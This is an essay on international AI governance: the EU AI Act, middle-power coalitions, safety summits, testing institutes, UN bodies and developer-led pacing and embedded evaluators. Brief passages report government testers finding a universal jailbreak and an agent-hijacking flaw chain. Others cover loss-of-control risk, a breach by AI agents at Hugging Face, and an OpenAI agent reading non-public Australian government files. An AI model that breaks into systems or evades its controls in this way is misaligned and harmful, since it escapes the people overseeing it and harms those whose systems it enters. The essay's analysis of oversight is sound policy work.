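A developer loses little by breaking a voluntary pledge, but it loses sales if it refuses a market-access condition, which is a rule that a product may be sold in a territory only if its maker meets set requirements. Coalition members would first agree on a requirement, such as independent testing before release. Each would then write it into law, give a regulator the power to demand proof, and accept test results approved by the other members, so that a developer needed only one approval for the whole group. Regulators could enforce a ban through the developer's local offices, its business customers and the cloud companies that host its models, but they could do much less about a model that people had already downloaded.

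The developer can comply everywhere, make a separate version for the coalition, or leave. Take a developer that earns a profit of 100 a year, of which 25 comes from the coalition's market. These figures, like the others in the example, are invented. Testing and paperwork cost 6, however many markets they cover, and maintaining a separate version costs another 5. The rule also makes the product later or less attractive, which cuts profits by a share *d* wherever the developer applies it. Its profit is then

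- 100(1 − *d*) − 6 if it complies everywhere,
- 25(1 − *d*) + 75 − 11 if it makes a local version,
- 75 if it leaves.

| Share of profit lost where the rule applies | Comply everywhere | Local version | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 90 | 88 | 75 |
| 20% | 74 | 84 | 75 |
| 60% | 34 | 74 | 75 |

Under the lightest rule, the developer complies everywhere, because an unrestricted version sold elsewhere would add only 3 in revenue and cost 5 to maintain. With a 20 per cent loss, a local version is the most profitable option. Once the loss passes 56 per cent, revenue from the coalition's market no longer covers the cost of serving it, and the developer leaves.

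A single country worth 8 of the 100 could not impose even the lightest rule, since the developer would earn 92 by leaving and 90 by complying. If two more countries of the same size adopted the same rule, the developer would earn only 76 by leaving, so it would comply. This is the main economic argument for a coalition of middle powers, and it works only if the members share one rule, because three different rules would mean three sets of tests.

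A version of a model made only for the coalition's market protects buyers there from a faulty product, but it does nothing about a system that escapes from a data centre in Texas. To reduce that danger, the coalition would have to regulate how developers train, test and secure their models. Developers usually train a model once and sell it everywhere, so they cannot easily follow such rules for one market only.

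If the developer in the example cannot offer a local version, it must either comply everywhere or leave. It stays only if the rule costs it less than 19 per cent of its profits. Regulators can therefore impose testing and reporting much more easily than a long pause, because no developer will give up more to stay in a market than the market is worth to it. The developer might also sell an older, compliant model in the coalition's territory while training the next one without following the rule. To prevent this, the coalition would have to apply the rule to every model the company trains, including those it never sells.

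### The EU's AI Act

The EU, with about 450 million people, adopted a law of this kind, the AI Act, in 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold Belfield proposed for the United States. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any serious risks it finds. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

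These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate models, either itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the provider to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

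The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. It might choose to pay if delaying a model for six months would cost more. A withdrawal order is a much stronger threat because the company must then make the choice in the table, between meeting the requirement and losing the market.

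The EU has postponed another part of the Act, the duties on "high-risk" uses. Duties for uses such as recruitment will apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028. The frontier duties remain in place, but the delay shows developers deciding whether to comply early that the EU will postpone its rules when companies complain that they are not ready.

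Most leading Western developers have chosen to cooperate. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how providers can meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act. Its refusal did not take it out of the market, and it must still obey the Act.

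### How far European rules travel

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread through markets without a treaty. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she gave five conditions for it. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to regulate and the will to set strict rules. It must regulate something that, unlike investors' money, cannot easily move elsewhere. And companies must find it impractical or too expensive to make different versions for different places. For example, after the EU required a common charging socket for phones, Apple switched its new iPhones to it worldwide.

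Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the argument to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They expected parts of the EU's rules to spread, particularly among large American companies whose products the Act would class as high-risk. The early draft they studied had no special duties for frontier models. The duties added later arguably fit Bradford's last condition better than the high-risk rules do, since a company can switch off a recruitment tool in Europe alone but cannot divide a model's training by region.

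However, companies can withhold software from one region more easily than they can change a phone's socket for it. In 2024 Meta did not release a version of its Llama model that could interpret images in the EU, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation. That dispute was mainly about personal data, but a developer could also keep a model that had failed a safety test out of the EU and release it elsewhere, leaving everyone outside Europe exposed to it.

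European buyers also need frontier models more than buyers of most products need any one supplier. When the US government's June order took Anthropic's models offline, European users lost access to them. If the European Commission ordered a model withdrawn, it would be choosing to impose the same loss. If the model was useful for defending computer networks, Europeans would also face attackers who still had equally good tools. The Commission would need a very strong case to give such an order, and developers know this.

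Washington could also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. A large coalition would be harder to punish than one country, but some members would suffer more than others, and Washington could offer exemptions to those that broke away. So the Brussels effect could probably spread independent testing, incident reporting and protection against theft, which cost a developer little compared with losing the European market, but it is very unlikely to bring about a pause.

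### A treaty to deter superintelligence

In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues propose that middle powers form a coalition to deter anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence, which is AI that would greatly outperform humans at almost everything. They do not assume that either superpower will cooperate at the start.

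Proponents argue that a race between superpowers to build advanced AI would endanger every other country. AI that can do AI research may speed up its own improvement, so the country that is ahead may stay ahead and eventually become too strong to resist. The race could then end with one superpower dominating the world, a losing power attacking while it still could, or humans losing control of the technology. Middle powers cannot win such a race, and none can stop it alone.

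A country in that position can ally itself with one superpower, a strategy Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". It pays off only if the chosen superpower wins, avoids a catastrophic war, keeps its AI under control and afterwards respects the independence of an ally it no longer needs. If, for illustration, the chances of these were 60, 80, 80 and 70 per cent, each given the ones before, the chance of all four would be about 27 per cent (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7). An alliance that looks safe at each step may therefore be a poor bet overall.

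Resisting is also risky, because a coalition has to form, its pressure has to work in time, and its members have to survive the retaliation. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the plan would have a one-in-eight chance of success. A member whose coalition failed could end up worse off than an ordinary ally, because it would have made an enemy of the superpower it then depended on. The argument therefore needs some evidence that resistance has better odds, and it is much weaker for anyone who doubts that a lead in AI would be decisive.

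Members of the proposed agreement would accept limits and verification at home, control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of non-members' AI services. The agreement would define red lines for dangerous research and a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In the most extreme case, members could treat the development of superintelligence as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Members would impose each penalty together so that an outsider could not retaliate against one of them alone.

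The agreement would take effect only when its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, a government could sign without paying for sanctions too weak to work. This threshold is a sensible answer to Schelling's problem that nobody wants to go first.

The coalition of 20 countries that signed the September call is still far from that size, with roughly 15 per cent of world output and only about 6 per cent of world population. Adding the rest of the EU would raise its share of output to about a quarter, well above the threshold, but its share of population to only about 9 per cent. The coalition would need India or several other very large developing countries, and none of these countries has signed.

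The coalition's threats to isolate the United States or China economically would also be hard to believe. Many likely members depend on American weapons, cloud services and military protection, and they trade heavily with China. Isolating either country would hurt them badly, and each would be tempted to leave it to the others. Under such pressure, a member might leave the coalition, as Finland left the landmine convention.

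The claim to self-defence is the weakest part. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and few lawyers would accept that a training run is an armed attack. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, so a strike on one of their data centres could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to prevent. Members would also need to know when a secret project had crossed a red line, and their intelligence could be wrong.

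The lower steps are more practical and do not depend on the upper ones. Some middle powers host stages of the chip supply chain that others cannot quickly replace, and they could make exports conditional on safety without threatening force. But this would work better as a bargaining position than as a permanent ban, because the excluded power would start building replacements.

### Leicht's criticism and the case for pooling

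Anton Leicht, a researcher on AI policy and middle powers, thinks these countries tend to overestimate their influence. In his view, those that try to build their own frontier AI usually end up with systems and data centres that quickly fall behind, and conferences on global rules do little to change what the leading developers do. He would rather see middle powers secure reliable access to the best foreign models and gain bargaining power by building up industries that the AI leaders need.

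The September call illustrates his concern. Its supporters are mostly consumers of AI, according to reporter.gr, and many analysts doubt that a standards body could achieve much without American and Chinese support. A government that devotes its diplomatic effort to such a body may also neglect the more urgent task of ensuring that its hospitals and power companies can get the models they need to defend themselves.

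One reply is that middle powers might overcome their individual weakness by working together. According to a memo from Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies can adopt foreign AI systems and accept that another state may cut them off, or they can limit their use of AI and fall behind economically and militarily. The memo recommends instead that "bridge powers" pool their computing power, energy, data and skilled people to build frontier models together.

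The *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) makes the case in more detail, arguing that existing, planned and achievable computing capacity in Europe and other bridge powers would probably be enough to train frontier models in the next few years. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

Both claims are weaker than they look. The figure of 87 includes people born elsewhere who now work in California, and a partnership would have to persuade them to move. The *Blueprint* concedes that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment, so Leicht's objection about falling behind still applies to this bigger and more expensive project. Another frontier developer would also be another place from which a dangerous system could escape. A partnership that kept to strict rules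 might be worth that risk, but its existence alone would not make American or Chinese developers safer.

Middle powers can influence safety without matching the leading AI developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before their release, on a tiny fraction of what it costs to build one. A group of countries that shared such expertise could judge developers' claims for themselves and write requirements that a regulator could check. If complying cost developers far less than losing access to those countries' combined market, they would probably accept the requirements worldwide. Leicht's advice about access would also help, because a country with a dependable supply of models and some industries that others need is better placed to insist on a rule.

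This reply is a large concession. It means that middle powers could improve testing and reporting, but the United States, China and the companies would still decide whether to slow AI development.

### Canada, Japan, South Korea and India as organisers

The European Union already has an AI law and a large market, but other countries might see a group run from Brussels as a way to export European regulation. An organiser outside Europe could ease that concern. Canada, Japan, South Korea and India would each add something, although none is an obvious choice.

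Canada has been the most willing. It signed both the September and the Paris texts, and Carney has proposed an international "technology stability" board to regulate AI. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, was more cautious. When reporters asked whether Canada was taking a leading role in these efforts, he pointed to domestic laws (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). He also cited a $150 million investment in work on safer systems by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer. Canada is investing $1.6 billion, more than ten times as much, in the Canadian developer Cohere. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, so it would be exposed if Washington objected to a stricter coalition.

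Japan has more experience of getting countries with different systems to agree. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it led the Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). This flexibility would help bring cautious governments into a network of testing institutes. It is less suited to a market-access condition, which depends on everyone applying the same rule. Japan's 2025 AI law also has no penalties for developers.

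South Korea probably has the best combination of assets. Its companies make memory chips that developers need, and its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, includes safety duties for the largest models. At a 2024 summit it co-hosted with Britain, companies from several countries made safety commitments, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Few governments outside China and the United States could have persuaded companies from both countries to join the same list. But the maximum fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars), which is too small to matter to a frontier developer, and the country did not sign the September call. To lead on market access, it would first have to give developers a stronger reason to comply with its own law.

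The three Asian candidates belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. So do Finland and Norway, according to the Norwegian Government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. These countries could use the initiative to raise safety with the United States, but the United States could also withhold the benefits of membership from them. The initiative's purpose is to secure supplies, so its members have not agreed to restrict those supplies for safety reasons.

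India would enlarge a coalition the most. With its 1.4 billion people, the September signatories and the rest of the EU would together have more than a quarter of the world's population. India could also speak to developing countries that might see a European proposal as an attempt to hold them back. Its market is worth less to developers today than its size suggests, because most Indian users pay little or nothing. In 2025 OpenAI gave Indian users a free year of one of its paid plans, which suggests it values them mainly as future customers.

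The Indian government has shown little interest in helping to lead international coordination on AI safety. Its November 2025 AI guidelines relied on existing laws instead of proposing a new one, and it has signed neither of the autumn's declarations. A coalition that wanted India to join would probably have to offer more than a say in decisions, such as affordable access to computing power and tested models. The September call's request that every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation could be a start, if the richer signatories were willing to pay for it.

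## The case for convening states and the United Nations

A country with little computing power and a modest market can still bring rivals together for talks. It can also employ people who understand frontier systems well enough for others to rely on their judgement. Young would call the first entrepreneurial leadership and the second intellectual leadership. Both should work best in an assurance problem.

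Suppose government A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B's developers are keeping to an agreed limit. In the earlier assurance example, A holds back only if that chance is above 50 per cent, so it presses ahead. Then a testing body that A trusts reports that B's developers are complying. If the body clears 90 per cent of developers that comply and 20 per cent of those that cheat, A's estimate should rise to 75 per cent (0.36 out of 0.48), and A should hold back. The figures are invented, but they show how a body with no power to punish anyone could change what a government does, though it would still need B's permission to inspect its developers.

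### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He wanted governments to agree that frontier AI carried grave risks, and he invited China despite objections in his own party. China and the United States both signed the summit's declaration, which acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

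| Summit | Host's main aim | Signed the main text | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Agreement on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No prominent refusal |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, together with innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, public benefit and sustainability | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, Britain |
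| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and wider access to AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | No major AI power |
| Geneva, June 2027 (planned) | Shared prosperity and trustworthy use | | |

None of these texts is legally binding. At Seoul, ministers promised to prepare proposals for the next summit, in France, on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. But President Macron used the Paris summit mainly to attract investment and promote AI in the public interest, and governments did not agree on any thresholds. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement because it gave too little practical detail on governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States had nearly the opposite complaint, with Vice President JD Vance warning delegates that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

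India wanted developing countries to share in the benefits of AI. The United States signed the New Delhi text, which mostly described voluntary initiatives. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said his government rejected global governance of AI. In just over two years, the number of signatories had roughly tripled, and the commitments on dangerous models had weakened. Like the G20's Carolina Principles, the text committed its signatories to little, so nearly everyone could support it.

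Part of the problem is that each host chooses its own agenda, and nobody in Paris was responsible for finishing what ministers had promised in Seoul. Switzerland, the next host, wants to create stable and effective processes for dialogue (NDTV, *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, 2026). It has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge, with a federal budget of nearly 6 million francs (ICTjournal, *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Gianotti used to run CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where scientists from rival countries have long worked together. A permanent secretariat that tracked old promises would be a more useful result than another declaration, particularly since the host changes again in 2028, when the United Arab Emirates takes over (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

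Two projects from Bletchley survived the changes of agenda. One was a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, which has since appeared in two full editions. The other was government testing of frontier models. At Bletchley, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading developers that state testers should examine new models before and after release.

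### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain had already set up a £100 million taskforce to study frontier AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is the best-funded government body of its kind, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

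Under voluntary agreements, developers give the institute access to models before release. Its staff measure whether a model could help with hacking or biological weapons, and try to bypass its safeguards. They report weaknesses to the developer and publish some of their results. In return, developers get expert testing informed by British security agencies, which know things about weapons and hacking that companies do not.

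The institute also gives away its tools. Its Inspect software, released in 2024, lets anyone run the same test on different models and compare the results. Other governments' testers, independent researchers and some developers use it. Sharing a testing tool is the easiest kind of coordination, so Britain did not have to force anyone to adopt Inspect.

British law does not punish a developer that refuses a test. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released the model on 1 September 2026 without giving the UK institute access beforehand, the first time it had done so. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had been able to use the model. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before, so Anthropic's refusal did not end its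 work.

Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it by saying "they're American companies". The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who was in New York that week presenting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and proposing a leading role for the institute.

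The administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that month that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He warned in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

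The British institute's access to models depends on Washington as well as on the developers, because the US administration could ask developers to suspend it. This weakens Britain's claim to be an honest broker. If the institute reported that an American model was safe, China could reasonably ask whether it was protecting its access. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Britain alone is a small market for a frontier developer. The European Commission already has the legal power to evaluate models, so it could apply British methods to developers that would not volunteer.

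### What testing and summits have changed

Summit declarations have done little to change what developers do. At a meeting on AI safety during the New Delhi summit, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said standards have no impact without an agency to enforce them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The thresholds promised at Seoul illustrate his point, because no agency had the job of setting them.

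Testing has a better record. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI made engineering fixes and further trained the filters that catch dangerous requests. The institute's American counterpart found that an attacker could combine flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, to take control of the systems the agent could reach. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

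Anthropic described a larger change the same month. British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. Anthropic restructured its safeguards because blocking only that method would have left similar attacks open.

These are the companies' own accounts. Both had a commercial reason to welcome the help, since a developer loses customers when its safeguards fail in public, and private testing lets it fix flaws first. Neither reported cancelling a model or delaying one for long because of the findings. Government testers have made some models harder to misuse, but no public evidence shows that they have slowed the race to build them.

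One summit deadline also seems to have prompted companies to act. In Seoul, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and Meta and xAI had each published their first by the time it opened. Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already had frameworks, so the deadline probably mattered most to companies that didn't. A specific task with a date is easier to check than a declaration, and a company that misses the date has to explain itself in front of its rivals.

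### The network of institutes and Singapore's research agenda

If every government wrote its own tests, developers would face slightly different demands in each country, and regulators could not be sure what one another's results meant. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 to reduce this problem. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which was the first chair.

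In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The United States remained a member through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Trump administration had also dropped the word "safety" from that center's name six months earlier. The network's new name suits a technical group that compares methods, which may have made it easier for an administration opposed to global regulation to stay.

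Members have run the same tests on the same models to see whether they get the same results. Their first joint exercise used a version of Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download. Later exercises covered several languages and AI agents. Small choices, such as how many steps an agent may take, can change a score considerably, so members have to do this work before they can agree to accept one another's results. They can test an open model without anyone's permission, but for a closed frontier model they depend, like Britain, on developers voluntarily granting access.

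China is not a member, although a group of Chinese institutions formed a counterpart in February 2025. Singapore has tried to connect the two sides through scientists instead of governments. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American developers and Chinese universities. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities lists research to help developers and regulators assess the risks of a system, build systems that reliably do what people intend, and keep control of them once they are in use.

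The document avoids saying which rules governments should adopt, which made agreement much easier. It concentrates on problems where even competitors gain from sharing, much as rival aircraft makers benefit from learning why a plane crashed. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues took a similar approach when they looked for subjects on which geopolitical rivals could safely work together.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, told the New Delhi meeting that small states cannot dictate rules for systems built elsewhere but can help turn science into policy. She compared the task to deciding how far apart aircraft must stay on a runway, which takes research, testing and simulation before anyone writes a rule. Singapore was then preparing a second edition of its research priorities. The first edition gave scientists in both countries a common list, but none of its supporters promised to fund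 the research or agreed to change how a developer works.

### The United Nations

The United Nations has the best claim to speak for the countries that neither build frontier AI nor belong to a testing network, because it includes everyone, while Singapore and Britain choose whom to invite. In the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

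Many of these governments cannot evaluate an advanced model themselves. The UN's scientific panel gives them evidence that did not come from Washington, Beijing or a developer. Its members come from 37 countries and include a finding only if it has broad scientific support, as co-chair Maria Ressa explained in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Their preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, put the US share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent.

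Although the UN has universal membership, not every member supports the panel. When the General Assembly appointed it in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel started work despite American opposition, which is an advantage of majority voting over consensus.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its brief on the Hugging Face breach and the danger of losing control of AI. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. According to the panel, researchers had long warned that this could happen when a system has a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in the breach. The panel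 did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as reassuring.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes no recommendations, because the General Assembly asked it for reports that inform policy without prescribing it. Instead, it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt. Not recommending policies probably helps the panel keep the trust of countries that disagree about regulation, but someone else has to turn its findings into proposals.

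The UN's record on speed is mixed. Member states agreed to create the panel in September 2024, and its preliminary report came out 21 months later. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reports the panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, it would have grown 8- to 38-fold over those 21 months. The first comprehensive assessment is not due until 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. Yet the panel's brief on the breach appeared just two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The panel could work quickly because its findings do not need UN approval, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line.

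Governments discussed the preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains that smaller coalitions would work out common methods that others could then adopt. Costa Rica suggested reaching a minimum by 2027, which Chatham House thinks could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports in compatible formats.

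Compatible incident reports would be valuable even without enforcement. If a certain kind of failure has a 10 per cent chance of occurring in any one country in a given year, that country will probably see no cases, and a single case would look like bad luck. If 20 such countries pooled their reports, and the failures were independent, they would have about an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one case that year (1 − 0.9²⁰). They would see two a year on average, so a pattern would be visible within a year or two.

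Chatham House concedes that the dialogue cannot bind the United States or China. It also warns that António Guterres's successor as secretary-general could neglect the dialogue, although only the General Assembly could abolish it. Guterres has gone further than the Geneva proposal. He welcomed the September call for control of frontier models and urged states to explore the new institution it proposed, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

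### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member. It had met on AI in 2023 and 2024, but its session of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on safety risks such as loss of control. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that AI falls within the council's responsibility for peace because it makes dangerous knowledge about hacking and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Australia's prime minister said the same day that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read non-public files.

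According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the council for common testing standards, better verification, international reporting of serious incidents and agreements against using AI to make biological weapons. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xinhua reported that Russia wanted each country to decide on its own controls.

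The session was a briefing, so the council had no resolution to vote on. When it discussed technology again on 24 November, much of the session concerned military uses, and Guterres repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. The scientific panel cannot advise the council on military AI because its remit excludes it.

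A binding resolution of the UN Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. China and the United States, the two countries with most frontier AI, can therefore each block any rule that would restrain them. The council has still made binding rules about dangerous technology when all five saw a common threat. In 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

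A resolution on AI similar to Resolution 1540 might require every state to make its developers protect powerful models from theft and report serious incidents. The United States and China could both support these requirements without giving up an advantage over each other. Open models would be the hardest part to negotiate, as they are for the protocol against terrorist access that Bessent described in May. States have applied Resolution 1540 unevenly, and many poorer ones needed help to write the laws. But a resolution on AI would cover countries that weren't invited to any summit, including any where a developer might move to escape stricter rules.

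## The case for leadership by the developers

Developers would have to carry out whatever rules governments write. They decide when a training run starts, what safeguards apply to it and whether anyone outside the company can use the resulting model. A company can change its practices without a vote in parliament, and an agreement among a few companies would cover most of the leading systems.

Developers can move quickly, as events in the autumn of 2026 showed. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and 33 days later Anthropic announced that six outsiders had nearly the same access as its own staff. The UN's scientific panel took far longer to produce its first report. Admitting six people to one company is much simpler than getting 193 governments to set up a panel, but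 no government's testers appear to have comparable access to a developer's internal work.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes common methods for testing models and helped create a research fund of more than $10 million. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This arrangement needs little enforcement because each member gains from hearing about attacks that might also work on its own models, but the forum cannot order a member to delay a model.

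Sixteen companies made commitments that went further at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a framework explaining how they would stay below them. If they could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they promised not to develop or deploy it. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them.

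The companies kept these promises unevenly. By the end of 2025 about a dozen of the twenty had published a framework. xAI published a draft before the Paris summit, and the final version, promised within three months, took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a full safety report, and that August sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and nobody was responsible under the commitments for deciding who was right.

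### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Employees cannot commit their employers to anything, but the signatories knew the companies from the inside, and their appeal to the government suggests that they did not expect the companies to slow down unaided.

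Two months later, Amodei (2026), a chief executive, made a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun anyone's ability to control it. Second, the bad behavior of the agents that attacked Hugging Face made him fear that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. He did not want to halt training, and he proposed three steps that companies and governments could take in any order.

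The first is to embed evaluators. Each developer would give an outside team continuing access, similar to an employee's, to its models, training methods and staff. The team would check whether the company followed its stated practices, report incidents and help judge whether models behaved as intended. An ordinary outside tester sees a finished model for a limited time, while an embedded evaluator could notice a problem during training, or in a model the company never meant to sell.

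In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that this could mean checkpoints. For example, a model able to break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer could go further. Companies might also limit the computing power in a training run or the use of AI to improve AI. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, with serious attention to verification.

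Anthropic took only the first step alone. The second requires its rivals and the third requires governments.

### What the other developers promised

Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI, now called SpaceXAI, also agreed, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address the danger that prompted the essay, because OpenAI had already decided not to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

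Meta's leaders did not endorse the essay that day. The company made its first pledge on evaluators later that month in the White House accord, in which Meta, Google and xAI also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, also signed the accord, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that a company unsure of a product's safety should not release it.

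The companies agreed that someone should monitor them and, in general terms, that a slower pace would be good. None of these statements set a date, a limit on training or a maximum rate of progress.

### Whether the evaluators are in place

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. On 15 October it announced a team of six from METR, the non-profit that had helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The METR team has company computers, desks and internal tools, and employees may talk to its members as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team cannot access customers' data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built.

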